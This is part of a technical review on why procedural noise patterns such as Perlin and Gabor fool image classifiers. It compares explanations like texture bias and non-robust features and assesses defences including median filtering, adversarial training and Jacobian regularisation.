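### Why one pattern works on many images

The first convolution only multiplies and adds, so a given perturbation changes its outputs by the same amounts on every photograph, except where pixels are clipped at black or white. This does not explain why the perturbation so often changes the label.

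Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, use the shape of decision boundaries to explain why universal perturbations exist. Suppose the nearest point on the boundary is 1 unit away from an image. If the boundary is flat, moving the image at right angles to the shortest route never crosses it. If the boundary bends around the image in a circle of radius R, the same movement crosses it after √(2R − 1) units, which is 3 for a radius of 5 and about 10 for a radius of 50. The paper calls such a boundary positively curved and proves that a small universal perturbation exists if many images share directions in which their boundaries curve this way strongly enough.

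Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 100 training images from CIFAR-10 to find the directions in which the decision boundary of LeNet, a small convolutional network, curves most on average. Random vectors made from only these directions changed the label of nearly 85% of new images. Their ℓ2 norm was a fifth of what ordinary random noise needs to change the label of most images. The boundary was nearly flat in most other directions. A second network, NIN, shared some of the curved directions, which would explain why universal perturbations transfer between networks.

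Procedural noise might work so often because much of it lies in these shared directions. No one appears to have measured this, although doing so would only require projecting Perlin patterns onto those directions.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) found in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that moving an image along one of the curved directions, forwards or backwards, steadily raised the score of one class, almost regardless of what the image showed. On CIFAR-10, adding faint diamond-shaped stripes to an image of a deer made the network classify it as a frog. They argue that the network uses these directions to classify ordinary images, so suppressing them would also reduce accuracy. Most procedural patterns don't favour one class, so they probably combine several of these directions.

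A third account compares the influence of the pattern and the photograph on the network's output. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) ran an image, a perturbation and their sum through VGG-19 separately, then calculated how closely the 1,000 class scores for the sum correlated with the scores for each part. In one example where they added two photographs together, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.19, and the network gave the sum the same label as the first photograph. Across 1,000 such pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the photographs in 445 cases, and in 96% of those it was the photograph with the higher correlation.

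With moderate Gaussian noise, the photograph remained the main influence, with a correlation of 0.91. With a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion", the photograph's correlation fell to nearly zero and the perturbation's was higher. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the perturbation acts as a dominant feature and the photograph as noise. An untargeted universal perturbation dominated less strongly. When the perturbation was computed for a single image, the photograph still had more influence than the perturbation, even though the label changed. These correlations come from one photograph in the main text.

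This account fits the Gabor pattern that got so many images labelled "window screen", but fits most procedural noise poorly. If the pattern dominated and the photograph hardly mattered, most images with the same pattern would get the same few labels, which rarely happens. The typical pattern seems to weaken or distort the evidence for the true class, and what remains of the photograph helps determine the wrong label.

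### Hidden activations and the missing test

In their Gabor paper, Co and colleagues left measuring hidden activations under procedural noise to future work. No such measurement seems to have appeared since.

The nearest recent study, *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025), concerns optimised patterns. Sun, Sun and Zhao converted the activations in each layer into shares that add up to 1 and calculated their entropy, −Σ p log p, which is low when a few neurons dominate. For example, four neurons with equal shares have an entropy of 1.39, but if one has a share of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17.

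Seven networks were tested with targeted universal perturbations made with the method of Zhang and colleagues. On ResNet-50, the perturbations hardly changed the entropy in shallow layers. In the middle layers, the entropy fell for some images, and in the deep layers it was clearly lower than for clean images. The dominance that Zhang and colleagues found in the output thus seems to develop gradually through the layers. This doesn't refute the low-level hypothesis, because a pattern could strongly activate many early filters without a few dominating. Random procedural noise may also behave differently, since it has no target class.

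Measuring activations would still not identify the cause, because every perturbation passes through the first layer and will change something there. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes methods that only observe activations from the search for components that cause a behaviour.

*Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (2019) reports an experiment that comes closer. It ranks the first-layer filters by the sum of their absolute weights. This sum times the budget is the most that any perturbation can change a filter's output, which was 1,024 in the striped example. Masking the noise of a universal perturbation in the top half of the ranking restored most of the lost accuracy. On 1,000 training images, accuracy reached 56% for CaffeNet, 68% for GoogLeNet and 67% for VGG-16. The harm from such perturbations therefore passes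 mainly through these higher-ranked filters.

*Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) found that smoothing a network's random spatial filters made it significantly more robust to gradient attacks. But neither gradient attacks nor optimised universal perturbations are a substitute for testing with Perlin or Gabor noise.

The missing test would apply the masking method to procedural noise:

1. Put photographs through the network with and without a Perlin pattern, and record how much each early filter's output changes.
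2. Run the noisy photographs again, but restore the clean outputs of the filters that changed most.
3. Do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen filters.
4. Put the noisy outputs of the most affected filters into a run with clean photographs.

If the attack works through a limited group of early filters, the second step should correct far more labels than the third, and the fourth should bring the errors back. Restoring the filters' outputs is better than deleting the filters, because deletion also removes information about the photograph and could itself cause errors. Repeating the test with random pixels would show whether procedural noise depends on particular filters or whether any perturbation causes errors through the same ones.

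## Texture, non-robust features and what networks learn

Even if a masking test traced the errors to a few early filters, it wouldn't explain why networks come to depend on something so easily disturbed. Three common explanations lead to different predictions for procedural noise:

| Explanation | Claim | Prediction for procedural noise |
|---|---|---|
| texture bias | networks recognise objects mainly by their surface | errors go to classes that look like the pattern, and networks that rely on shape are more robust |
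| non-robust features | networks use faint patterns that really do predict the label in photographs | the noise alters these patterns, and affects every network that has learned them |
| sensitivity to unfamiliar input | networks respond erratically to anything unlike their training images | errors scatter over many classes, and any sufficiently strange pattern causes them |

### Texture and shape in conflict

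*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, made texture bias a popular explanation. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the textures of another, to make images whose shape and texture suggest different objects, such as the outline of an airplane with the texture of clocks. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories. They mostly chose the category that matched the shape, while convolutional networks mostly chose the one that matched the texture.

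The usual shape score counts only the images for which a network gives the shape's class or the texture's class. If a network gives the shape's class for 200 of 1,200 images, the texture's class for 600 and something else for 400, its shape score is 200/800, or 25%. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020), six networks gave one of these two answers on only 669 to 877 of 1,200 images, so the score would leave out 27% to 44% of the images.

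Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the test. The texture fills the background as well as the object, so there is more texture than shape to detect. The texture also carries colour and pieces of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

### Where the wrong labels go

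Few patterns cause a network to assign most of the images they fool to one class, which every pattern should do if procedural noise worked by imitating a textured object. Even with the "window screen" pattern, the network classified only 23% of all images as window screens.

Optimised patterns can do much better. In *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019) computed one targeted pattern for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with a budget of 10. Most of these patterns made ResNet-50 classify between 50% and 70% of images as the chosen class.

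The procedural noise results don't rule out imitation. If a pattern spread its errors evenly over 1,000 classes, each would get about 0.1% of them. Even the 6.0% for the "quilt" pattern is sixty times that. Co and colleagues also found that "maze" and "shower curtain" were often among the five most common labels for Perlin noise. No label was consistently at the top for Gabor noise across all networks.

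Counting errors one label at a time could also hide a resemblance to textured classes as a group. In the noisy cat picture, two patterned fabrics, "shower curtain" and "quilt", have a combined probability of 0.376, slightly more than the three remaining cat classes at 0.354. If many noise patterns look a little like cloth, mesh and coral, the errors could spread over dozens of textured classes without any one standing out. A fairer test of whether noise imitates textures would add up the errors for all classes that people recognise by their surface and compare the total with that for random pixels.

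Co and colleagues think texture bias isn't enough to explain why small changes in texture alter the output so much, and attribute more of the effect to the networks' general sensitivity. They also point out that the noise disrupts YOLO v3, which has to locate objects as well as name them. This is weak evidence against texture bias, because a detector can use texture for both tasks.

### Networks trained to ignore texture

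Texture bias could also make the noise effective even if the noise doesn't resemble the texture of another class. If a network recognises a cat by its fur, bands drawn over the fur would hide the texture it relies on, and the wrong label could be almost anything. A network that relies on shape should then be less affected.

To train such networks, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by redrawing every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. This removes the original texture and keeps the overall shape. Co and colleagues tested universal perturbations on ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, on Stylized-ImageNet, or on both. These perturbations were optimised, so they are not procedural noise. With a budget of 10, a perturbation computed for the network under attack caused an error on 88.2% to 92.5% of images, whatever the training. They conclude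 that training on shape shifts the vulnerability to other features rather than removing it.

The results look different for patterns computed for another network. The network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet makes many mistakes even without a pattern, so the last two columns give the share of correctly classified images lost:

| Pattern computed for | Error, ImageNet training | Error, Stylized training | Lost, ImageNet training | Lost, Stylized training |
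|---|---|---|---|---|
| no pattern | 23.9% | 39.8% | | |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 92.5% | 48.3% | at least 90% | at least 14% |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet | 56.5% | 92.4% | at least 43% | at least 87% |
| VGG-19 | 50.1% | 44.6% | at least 34% | at least 8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 66.0% | 49.9% | at least 55% | at least 17% |

The VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 patterns are the better guide to procedural noise, because they were not fitted to either network. Both do far less damage to the network trained on stylised images. Training on both datasets also helped and barely reduced ordinary accuracy (from 76.1% to 74.6%). The minimum loss fell from 34% to 18% for the VGG-19 pattern and from 55% to 34% for the DenseNet-121 pattern.

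Shape training might well protect networks against Perlin noise, but these results don't show whether it does. VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 were trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the patterns made from them may exploit weaknesses found only in networks trained the same way, whereas Perlin patterns are not tuned to either kind of training. Even if the stylised network did resist Perlin noise, shape bias might not be the reason. Its training images were covered in irrelevant brushwork, which could have taught it to ignore bands. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that stylised images can improve robustness independently of shape bias.

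Relying on shape can be a disadvantage. *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection* (2019) describes attacks computed against edge-detection networks and then tested on image classifiers. A ResNet-50 trained on both datasets was 6 points less accurate than one trained on ImageNet alone under one attack, but 6 points more accurate under another. Perlin noise contains many edges, so relying on shape could make a network either more or less vulnerable to it.

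Adversarial training gives similarly ambiguous evidence. According to *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, it makes texture-biased networks shape-biased. In the original noise experiment, the noise fooled the adversarially trained network on fewer images than the normally trained one, as we would expect if texture bias made networks vulnerable. But adversarial training also changes which spatial frequencies a network responds to, which could explain the difference by itself.

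### Local shape

Instead of making networks choose between two cues, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. To disrupt shape, they cut each image of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the outline of the object, and a 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up its parts. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained for 20 people and several networks:

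| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The network with basic training performed fairly well on images with smoothed texture but badly on images cut into small, shuffled pieces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape, such as the contour of an ear or a wheel, and that modern training reduces this dependence.

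The comparison is biased towards this conclusion because it weakened shape more than texture. By the paper's own measures, the smoothing filter preserved 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle preserved only 18% of the shape. A network that relied heavily on texture could still have used what remained. The shuffle also creates straight false edges where pieces meet, and the 6 × 6 grid has two and a half times as many as the 3 × 3 grid. Some of the drop could come from these edges rather than from the missing shapes. Burgert and colleagues mention such artefacts among the limitations.

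Both readings fit procedural noise better than the idea that a pattern imitates an object's surface. Perlin bands add false contours everywhere and interrupt real ones, so they should confuse a network that relies on short pieces of contour. The resulting errors should be scattered across classes. If this explains the errors, the modern ResNet-50 and the CLIP model should be much less affected than the ResNet-50 networks of 2018. No one seems to have run this comparison.

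How much a network relies on a cue also depends on the kind of images it was trained on. Networks trained on aerial photographs relied more on texture and less on local shape than those trained on everyday pictures. Results for ImageNet may therefore be a poor guide to how procedural noise affects classifiers trained on other kinds of images.

### Non-robust features

People can see both texture and local shape. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks also learn from patterns people can't see, and that adversarial examples exploit these patterns.

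"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero when an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed to each image. A non-robust feature is useful on clean images but does not stay useful under such an attack.

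Suppose the task is to tell cats (1) from dogs (−1). The shape of the ears has an average of 0.5, and an attacker can lower it by at most 0.2, to 0.3, so the feature is robust. A faint regularity in the fur has an average of 0.6, but an attacker can lower it by 1.5, to −0.9. The fur predicts the label better than the ears do, but under attack it points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it does not favor the ears.

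To test whether adversarial perturbations really contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that look mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick another class, such as "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network classify the dog as a cat.
3. Change the label to "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on normal images with their correct labels.

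To a person, the new training set is a collection of errors. The networks still learned to classify normal photographs:

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| perturbed, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| perturbed, new label fixed by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing because all dogs get the same wrong label. A network that learned from visible features would give normal dogs that wrong label too, and would score close to zero. The accuracy in that row must therefore come from the perturbations. In the version with random labels, some of the accuracy could come from slight changes to visible features, but Gabriel Goh, whom Ilyas and colleagues cite, checked this and found the effect to be small.

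### Can a formula produce a useful feature?

Co and colleagues think universal perturbations probably exploit non-robust features that work across many images. This is harder to believe of procedural noise, at least if it means that the noise contains such features. The perturbations in the relabelling experiment came from a network trained on images of real cats and dogs, whereas procedural noise, as Yan and colleagues stress, requires no data, model or queries.

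If the experiment were repeated with Perlin noise, and every image got a random pattern and a random label, there would be no relationship between pattern and label to learn. If each class got its own fixed pattern instead, a network would quickly learn to recognise the ten patterns. This would help it with normal photographs only if the "cat" pattern happened to resemble something in photographs of cats.

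Texture bias and non-robust features are sometimes two descriptions of the same thing. A fine regular mesh, for example, is a good sign of a window screen, and a network that responds to a mesh that changes pixel values by only 16 levels has learned a useful feature that is easy to fake.

Most procedural patterns seem more likely to destroy evidence for the right class than to add evidence for a wrong one. If bands raise the fur feature in some photographs and lower it in others, the feature no longer predicts the class. It would then count as non-robust, even though the bands contain no information about cats or dogs. This damage should produce errors scattered across classes, as most procedural patterns do.

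Optimised universal perturbations fall in between. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, repeated the relabelling experiment with targeted universal patterns on a version of ImageNet with ten classes. Networks trained on these images reached 23.2% on normal photographs, compared with 74.5% when each image had its own perturbation. Guessing would give about 10%. The useful signal shrank as each pattern had to work on more images:

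| Images each pattern was computed for | Accuracy on normal photographs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% |
| 2 | 57.1% |
| 8 | 57.4% |
| 16 | 34.3% |
| 32 | 21.8% |
| 256 | 19.1% |

So universal patterns carry little that helps classify real photographs, even when they are computed from a network and aimed at a class. Random procedural noise is neither, so it presumably carries less.

In other respects, universal patterns are easier for people to understand. When enlarged, those of Park and colleagues contain recognisable dog heads, birds and outlines of cars. They also keep some of their effect when shifted across the image, whereas perturbations made for one image do no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. Procedural noise contains no recognisable objects, but shifting it should have little effect on how well it works, because a shifted Perlin pattern is another Perlin pattern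 with the same parameters.

### Adversarial examples without features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that some adversarial examples involve no useful features at all. He computed perturbations that fool one network while keeping ten others, trained in the same way from different starting weights, on the correct label. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8, the results were:

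| Attack | Target network gives the chosen class | A new network gives the chosen class | Accuracy after the relabelling experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's method | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The perturbations almost always fool their target network but rarely fool another, and a new network trained on images containing them learns nothing about normal images. Nakkiran calls them bugs, meaning accidents of one network rather than properties of the data.

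He also built a task in which the data contain no fragile features. Each image is entirely black or white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels misclassified almost every test image after changes of 0.01. The same kind of network was still robust after a single pass through the training data.

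In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues say they never claimed that features cause all adversarial examples. The perturbations that didn't carry over to other networks were also the ones from which networks learned nothing, which they see as support for their view.

This reasoning suggests that procedural noise also involves shared features, since a pattern that fools one network usually fools the others, but the argument is weaker for noise than for PGD. A PGD perturbation is fitted to one network, so if it also fools a second, the two must have something in common. A Perlin pattern isn't fitted to any network, and it could fool several because they all use convolutions, rather than because of anything they learned about the image classes.

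Procedural noise may not fit the usual division between features and bugs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which it describes as blind spots of a particular set of weights. Procedural noise clearly doesn't depend on one set of weights, but it could exploit a weakness that all convolutional networks share and that has nothing to do with useful features. In that case it would belong to neither group.

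*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are. They work well in supervised learning, where the training images have labels, but were hardly usable in three kinds of self-supervised learning, where networks learn from unlabeled images. Robust features did nearly as well as normal images in those three settings. Adversarial examples also rarely transferred from one kind of training to another. The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit a particular way of training.

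Comparing a supervised and a self-supervised network with the same architecture could help show why procedural noise fools networks. If the noise's effect depends on shortcuts from supervised learning, it should be much weaker on the self-supervised network. If the effect depends on convolution, it should be about equal on both.

### Unfamiliar input and procedural training images

Unfamiliarity is the simplest explanation for these errors, but it is not sufficient. No network in these experiments had seen photographs covered in bands, and networks are unreliable on new kinds of images. This predicts scattered errors, which is mostly what Co and colleagues found. But photographs covered in random pixels are also unlike the training images, and they cause far fewer errors. The pattern must also excite filters that later layers rely on, as coherent stripes do.

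Procedural noise is in one sense fairly familiar to networks, since it can imitate natural textures. Hirokatsu Kataoka and colleagues trained networks on computer-generated fractals in 2020, and Manel Baradad and colleagues used several kinds of artificial noise image in 2021. When both groups tested their networks on real photographs, this training was more useful than random starting weights, though generally less useful than training on photographs from the start. Images drawn by a formula must therefore share some low-level structure with photographs, such as edges at many scales.

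This makes it more likely that noise disturbs filters the network needs, but the evidence is indirect, because fractals differ from Perlin bands and a pattern that is useful for training may not work well as an attack.

### Which explanations are compatible

Texture bias and reliance on non-robust features are compatible explanations, since a faint surface texture can be a non-robust feature. Reliance on local shape is compatible with them too, because short contours predict the label in normal photographs, but bands in the noise can easily disturb them. Sensitivity to unfamiliar input is compatible with all of these if it means that filters trained on normal photographs respond too strongly to an unusual amount of structure.

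Most patterns cause errors spread widely across classes, so imitation of a single textured class can't be the main reason they work. The same patterns also work well on other networks, so they can't just be exploiting quirks of one network.

The remaining disagreement is about whether the disturbed features are useful. If they help the network classify clean photographs, a defence that makes the network ignore them should lower its accuracy on those photographs. A defence could remove them with almost no loss of accuracy if they are only a side effect of convolution.

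## Defences and what they show about the cause

A defence changes one thing about the input or the network, so its success or failure is evidence about the cause of the errors. For example, if removing fine detail stops the errors, fine detail probably caused them. The tests below date from 2018 to 2022, apart from one study from December 2025, and few let the attacker respond to the defence.

### Median filtering

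A median filter replaces each pixel value with the median of the values in a small window around it. If a 3 × 3 window holds the values 100 to 107 and a stray 200, the median is 104, so the stray value disappears, whereas it would pull an average up to about 114.

The filter is much less effective against stripes. On a plain grey area, a 3 × 3 filter has the following effects on patterns with a budget of 16:

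| Pattern | After the filter |
|---|---|
| single light pixel, or a light line one pixel wide | gone |
| stripes one pixel light, one pixel dark | same strength, but light and dark swap places |
| straight stripes two pixels wide or more | unchanged |
| smooth wave with a period of 10 pixels | peaks fall from 16 to about 13, slopes unchanged |
| random pixels of +16 or −16 | still +16 or −16, but in larger clumps |

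A straight stripe survives if it is wider than half the window, because most of the pixels in the window around any stripe pixel then belong to the stripe. A 5 × 5 filter therefore leaves stripes at least three pixels wide intact. A wider window would remove broader stripes, but also more of the photograph's detail.

The table also shows why a median filter struggles to remove patterns that jump between two extremes. The median is always one of the extremes, so the filter can move the pattern's edges but can't make it fainter. Co and colleagues suspected something like this when their noise partly survived filtering.

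Inception v3 was retrained with a median filter in front of it and tested with 1,000 Perlin and 1,000 Gabor patterns at budgets of 4, 8, 12 and 16. The filter lowered the mean and median universal evasion rates by 13.2 to 16.9 points for Perlin noise and by 7.2 to 10.8 points for Gabor noise. At a budget of 16, reductions of this size would bring the median Perlin rate from 57.7% to between 41% and 45%, and the median Gabor rate from 49.1% to between 38% and 42%.

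Assuming the filter left the network's ordinary error rate at 22.3%, it removed 37% to 48% of the extra errors from Perlin noise and 27% to 40% of those from Gabor noise. Perlin noise caused more extra errors without the filter, which accounts for some of the difference. Co and colleagues attribute the difference to the finer bands of Perlin noise.

A drop of at least 13 percentage points at a budget of 4 would be surprising, because such faint bands probably add few errors. The published figures may be relative reductions instead, in which case the filter had a smaller effect.

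### Other changes to the input

Yan and colleagues tried median, Gaussian and bilateral filters on four ImageNet networks, but none helped. A bilateral filter averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar brightness, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. They used ready-made networks without retraining them on filtered photographs, which may be why their median filter did worse than the one used with retraining.

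On the small CIFAR-10 images, a bilateral filter raised VGG-19's accuracy under both Worley patterns from 69–71% to about 86%. A denoising autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct a clean picture, raised it to about 87%.

Yan and colleagues think the number of classes explains the contrast, since ImageNet has 1,000 and CIFAR-10 has ten. Pattern size is a simpler explanation. A hundred Worley points are about 30 pixels apart on a 299-pixel ImageNet image but 3 pixels apart on a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image. The simplex grid was also ten times finer on CIFAR-10. A filter a few pixels wide can smooth away the small patterns but not the large ones.

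They then compared defences from a public benchmark. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet with a budget of about 12. Gaussian noise barely affects the undefended network, so the Gaussian noise column approximates accuracy on clean images.

| Defence | Gaussian | Gabor | Perlin | Worley, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (Inception v3) | 78.0% | 57.9% | 53.4% | 32.3% |
| JPEG compression | 77.1% | 55.8% | 55.5% | 34.4% |
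| random resizing and padding | 75.1% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 31.9% |
| ensemble adversarial training | 74.1% | 62.4% | 64.7% | 55.9% |
| feature denoising | 64.2% | 63.0% | 63.4% | 63.3% |

Randomly resizing and padding the image before the network classifies it made no difference to procedural noise attacks. This defence slightly changes the image's size and position, which should spoil an attack that depends on exact pixel positions.

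JPEG compression helped almost as little, although in the FogFool experiments it had cut the success of PGD, a pixel attack, on aerial photographs to about a fifth. Much of the harm from procedural noise must therefore come from structure that is too strong or too coarse for JPEG to remove.

### Adversarial training, weak and strong

The other two defences in the table change the network instead of the picture. In ensemble adversarial training, some of the adversarial training images are made by attacking other, fixed networks. Florian Tramèr and colleagues made these images with single-step attacks, which follow the gradient only once.

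In the main experiment by Co and colleagues, training on gradient-based attacks lowered the input-specific evasion rate of Inception ResNet v2 from 87.0% to 79.4% for Perlin noise and from 81.1% to 72.7% for Gabor noise. They concluded that this training doesn't carry over well to procedural noise.

The input-specific rate is a harsh measure, though, because it counts an input as fooled if just one of 1,000 attempts succeeds. For the single Perlin pattern they tested on all five networks, the training removed about a third of the extra errors. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, the gap between accuracy under Gaussian noise and under Perlin noise shrank from 25 percentage points to 9. The gap for Worley noise shrank the most, from 46 points to 18, although they single it out as the exception to the method's success.

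Single-step attacks are also a weak form of training. Stronger adversarial training uses PGD to look for the worst change within the budget, then adjusts the network's weights w to reduce the error on the result:

minimise over w: the average of max L(x + s, y; w), with no pixel change in s above ε,

where L is the network's error on image x with label y. The network has to resist the worst perturbation that PGD can find, and each new version of the network faces new attacks.

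Yan and colleagues tested networks trained in this way on CIFAR-10, again with a budget of about 12:

| Defence | Gaussian | Gabor | Perlin | Simplex, three versions | Worley, 50 or 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (ResNet-56) | 91.8% | 76.2% | 63.3% | 47.9% to 50.5% | 51.6% to 56.0% |
| PGD training | 87.2% | 85.2% | 85.5% | 85.5% to 86.2% | 85.9% to 86.0% |
| TRADES | 85.1% | 83.1% | 83.0% | 82.9% to 83.0% | 82.8% to 82.9% |
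| random self-ensemble | 85.8% | 83.8% | 85.4% | 85.4% to 85.6% | 85.5% to 85.8% |
| JPEG compression | 88.6% | 66.9% | 56.7% | 41.4% to 43.6% | 43.7% to 51.8% |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stable predictions under attack. Procedural noise does hardly more damage than Gaussian noise to networks trained with either method, although neither method trains on procedural patterns. Feature denoising, which combines PGD training with layers that smooth the network's activation maps, had a similar result on ImageNet, with about 63% accuracy under every procedural pattern. Training on gradient-based attacks can therefore protect against procedural noise if the attacks are strong enough.

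Random self-ensemble protects almost as well without training on attacked images. It adds random noise between the layers during training and averages several noisy predictions. Resistance to procedural noise may therefore depend more on making the network less sensitive overall than on training it against particular attacks.

Under Gaussian noise, PGD training lowers accuracy by about 5 points on CIFAR-10, and feature denoising lowers it by about 14 on ImageNet. We would expect such a loss if the features that procedural noise disturbs were useful for classifying clean photographs. But strong adversarial training also stops a network from using many other features, and the defended networks may differ from the undefended ones in architecture, so the loss can't be attributed to those features.

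The protection does not extend to every universal pattern. The feature-denoising network's accuracy was only 43% to 48% under universal perturbations that Yan and colleagues optimised on other networks. The undefended Inception v3 reached 63% under one of these, so the defence apparently made the network more vulnerable. That is odd for a network trained to withstand PGD, and some of Yan and colleagues' other figures are inconsistent, so the result needs an independent check.

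### Jacobian regularisation

Co and colleagues suggested a more direct way to reduce sensitivity, which is to penalise it during training. The measure of sensitivity is the Jacobian J(x), as in the singular vector attack, but with the class scores as outputs instead of the values in a hidden layer. The training loss becomes

L(x, y) + (β/2) · ‖J(x)‖²,

where ‖J(x)‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries and β sets the strength of the penalty.

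This limits universal perturbations because a small pattern s changes the class scores by about J(x)s. For a set of images xⱼ, the total change obeys

Σⱼ ‖J(xⱼ)s‖² ≤ ‖s‖² · Σⱼ ‖J(xⱼ)‖².

The small table from the singular vector attack has rows (3, −2, 1) and (1, −1, 2). The squares of its entries add up to 20, and the pattern (1, −1, 1) has a squared length of 3, so the squared length of the change can be at most 60. The actual value was 52. If training halved every entry, the limit would drop to 15 and the actual value to 13.

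Jacobian regularisation penalises sensitivity to coarse and fine patterns equally, because the squared responses have the same total whether we add them up by pixel or by spatial frequency. It therefore tests whether overall sensitivity matters.

*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) applied the Jacobian penalty in a second phase of training, after ordinary training. This made networks more robust to three attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) provided a way to estimate the penalty with less computation, and found that the penalty also helped against random pixel noise.

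Co and colleagues applied this method to universal perturbations in *Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021). They tested it on LeNet, a small convolutional network, using small greyscale images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Regularisation made the networks up to four times as robust to these perturbations, and the error on clean images stayed about the same.

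These networks could thus become much less sensitive without losing useful information. That may not be true of ImageNet networks, which must distinguish 1,000 classes, some of them by fine surface detail. Co and colleagues also tested only attacks optimised with gradients, not procedural noise. MNIST would be a poor dataset for that test, because the most effective single wave Tsuzuku and Sato found changed only 0.1% of a network's predictions on it.

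Combining several regularised networks may help further. *Jacobian Ensembles Improve Robustness Trade-offs to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) derives a guarantee of robustness to universal perturbations that grows with the number of networks. In its experiments, the combination had the highest weighted average of accuracy and robustness.

### Training on procedural noise itself

An obvious defence would be to add random Perlin and Gabor patterns to the training photographs. This would take little extra computation, because generating a pattern requires no gradient steps, and every image could get a new pattern. Yan and colleagues recommend training on procedural noise but didn't try it. Co and colleagues argue against training on every kind of attack in turn, because of the computation required and because new attacks will appear. There appears to be no published test of training with random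 Perlin or Gabor patterns.

Related experiments suggest that training a network against one pattern may not protect it against others or make it less sensitive in general. In the 2025 study of continual robust training, a network trained against a wood texture did poorly on Gabor noise. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the frequencies of fog, and it became less accurate under heavy fog.

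A useful test would be to train a network on Perlin noise with narrow bands, then try it on Perlin noise with wide bands, Gabor noise and Worley noise. The network should improve on all of them if it had learned to respond less strongly to repeated structure of any kind, but it would fail on the new types if it had only learned to ignore the bands it had seen.

### An autoencoder for object detection

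The most recent defence aims to remove Perlin noise from an image before it reaches an object detector. Song and colleagues placed an autoencoder in front of YOLOv5 and tested it on their vehicle images. A single setting of Perlin noise with a budget of 30 had cut the detector's mAP on those images by about 43%.

The autoencoder's encoder turns the picture into a set of activation maps at half the original resolution, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from them. Song and colleagues trained it on 18,135 vehicle images, all of them clean, to make each output match its input as closely as possible. They assumed that a network that has learned to rebuild clean images will leave out anything that doesn't belong in one.

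| Overlap required | mAP without noise | mAP with noise | mAP after the autoencoder | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.486 | 0.278 | 0.308 | 14% |
| 0.75 | 0.300 | 0.168 | 0.160 | none |
| average over 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.289 | 0.164 | 0.170 | 5% |

Song and colleagues report improvements of 10.8% and 3.7%, but these are relative to the low scores under attack. The detector regained about a seventh of the score it had lost to the noise at the loose overlap requirement, and about a twentieth on average. At the strict requirement its score fell slightly further, which Song and colleagues attribute to the loss of fine detail in the rebuilt picture.

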